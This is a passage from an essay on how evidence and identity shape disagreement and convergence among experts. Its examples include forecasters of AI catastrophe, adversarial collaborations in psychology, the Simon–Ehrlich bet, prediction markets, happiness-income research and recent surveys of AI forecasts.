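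Such starting points strongly affect how much evidence it would take to reach agreement. An estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, a piece of evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence that was twice as likely would move them only from 0.12% to 0.24%, so they could weigh every argument correctly for eight weeks and still barely change their estimate.

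Motives may still have played a part. Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried participants. Many of these participants probably had friends or colleagues who cared a lot about AI risk. Whether their own peers would change their minds was among the questions that both groups found most informative. The researchers think people would mainly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but someone who wanted to agree with their friends would also find the question informative.

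### Rivals who design a study together

Researchers with opposing theories can run an adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and publish the result whichever way it turns out. This makes it harder for either side to choose a method that favours its own theory, or to dismiss the method afterwards.

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together psychologists who disagreed about how politics relates to rigid thinking. Some thought conservatives are more rigid, some thought the left and right are equally rigid, and others thought extremists are more rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and threw out every one that any of them considered unfair. The only one left was how much people change their minds when they see evidence.

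In two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, people rated political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. For example, some read evidence that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others that state economies do better under Republican governors. Liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, liberals raised theirs by 14.7 and conservatives by 12.8. People with more extreme views also changed their ratings slightly less. All these differences were very small compared with how much individuals varied.

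The psychologists agreed about the results, but no one had to give up a theory. Bowes told PsyPost, in Dolan's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (2025), that the results gave some support to the claims about conservatives and extremists. But Bowes added that the effects were so small that one could reasonably read them as showing that the two sides are equally rigid. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter, which made it easier to start working together but also let everyone claim some support at the end.

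This outcome seems typical. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Scholars often thought the results favoured their own side, and none thought they favoured the other side more.

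That last finding looks like motivated reasoning, since it would be surprising if nobody's opponent had ever come out ahead. Isch and colleagues accept that explanation as possible, along with two others. They had contacted 87 people, and those who felt they had lost may have been less willing to reply. In many projects, each theory also turned out to be right under different conditions. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would consider doing it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research.

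Some theories are too different to test cleanly against each other. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains that researchers may have to choose an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction. For some theories, that prediction may be minor and depend on extra assumptions. If it fails, supporters can drop an assumption and keep the theory.

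### Would betting help?

People who bet on a disagreement have to name a result that would prove them wrong, and pay if it happens. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in ten years, adjusted for inflation. Ehrlich expected a growing population to cause shortages. All five got cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich paid Simon $576.

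Paul Ehrlich didn't change his mind about population after losing his bet with Julian Simon on metal prices, and he had some reason not to. Metal prices over a single decade were weak evidence about the effects of population growth. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that he would have won the same bet in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

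Prediction markets combine many such bets. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science*. Beforehand, other researchers traded contracts that paid out if a particular experiment replicated. Thirteen did, and the market prices pointed to the right outcome for 18 of the 21, so the traders as a group evidently knew a lot about which findings to trust.

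But people can trade at a market price and still disagree. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an outside review next year finds that commission is best for the firm. Dana thinks there is a 57% chance of this, so she buys one and expects to gain 17 cents. Tom thinks there is an 18% chance, so he sells it to her and expects to gain 22 cents. Both are pleased with the trade, and neither has changed their estimate. Each ought to wonder why the other is so willing to trade, but the experiments on traders suggested that people often don't.

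Regular scoring may do more, because it gives people repeated chances to notice that they were wrong. In 2019 Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people's political attitudes more moderate. But people can become more moderate without coming to agree on any particular fact. Scoring also works best for questions that will be answered soon, and the most heated disagreements are often about questions that won't be.

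### When experts do converge

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-analysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In 2023 they jointly reported that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth of people, and only above about $100,000. The earlier survey's questions were good at identifying unhappy people but poor at telling fairly happy people from very happy ones.

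The happiness researchers had a big advantage over the people arguing about extinction, because they could check each new idea against existing data. The answer also left each of them partly right, and few people's friendships or politics depend on where a graph of happiness levels off.

Forecasts about AI have also converged on one question. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question was how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average forecasts of people who answered twice, about nine months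 apart:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups raised their forecasts, and the superforecasters, who had expected less, raised theirs more. Two groups with different priors should converge in this way when they see the same strong evidence.

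The forecasters were getting evidence quickly. In April 2026, the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

Identity may also have mattered less here, because the institute asked these people for their forecasts one by one, whereas the 2023 project had divided its participants into a worried camp and a sceptical one. But the two projects also asked different questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from faster feedback and how much from the absence of camps.

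The agreement is also narrower than the averages suggest. Using the same series of surveys, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that disagreement between individual experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, so two groups can have similar averages while their members remain far apart. The question also covered only how much AI will matter, and people who agree that it will matter more than electricity did can still disagree completely about whether it will kill them.
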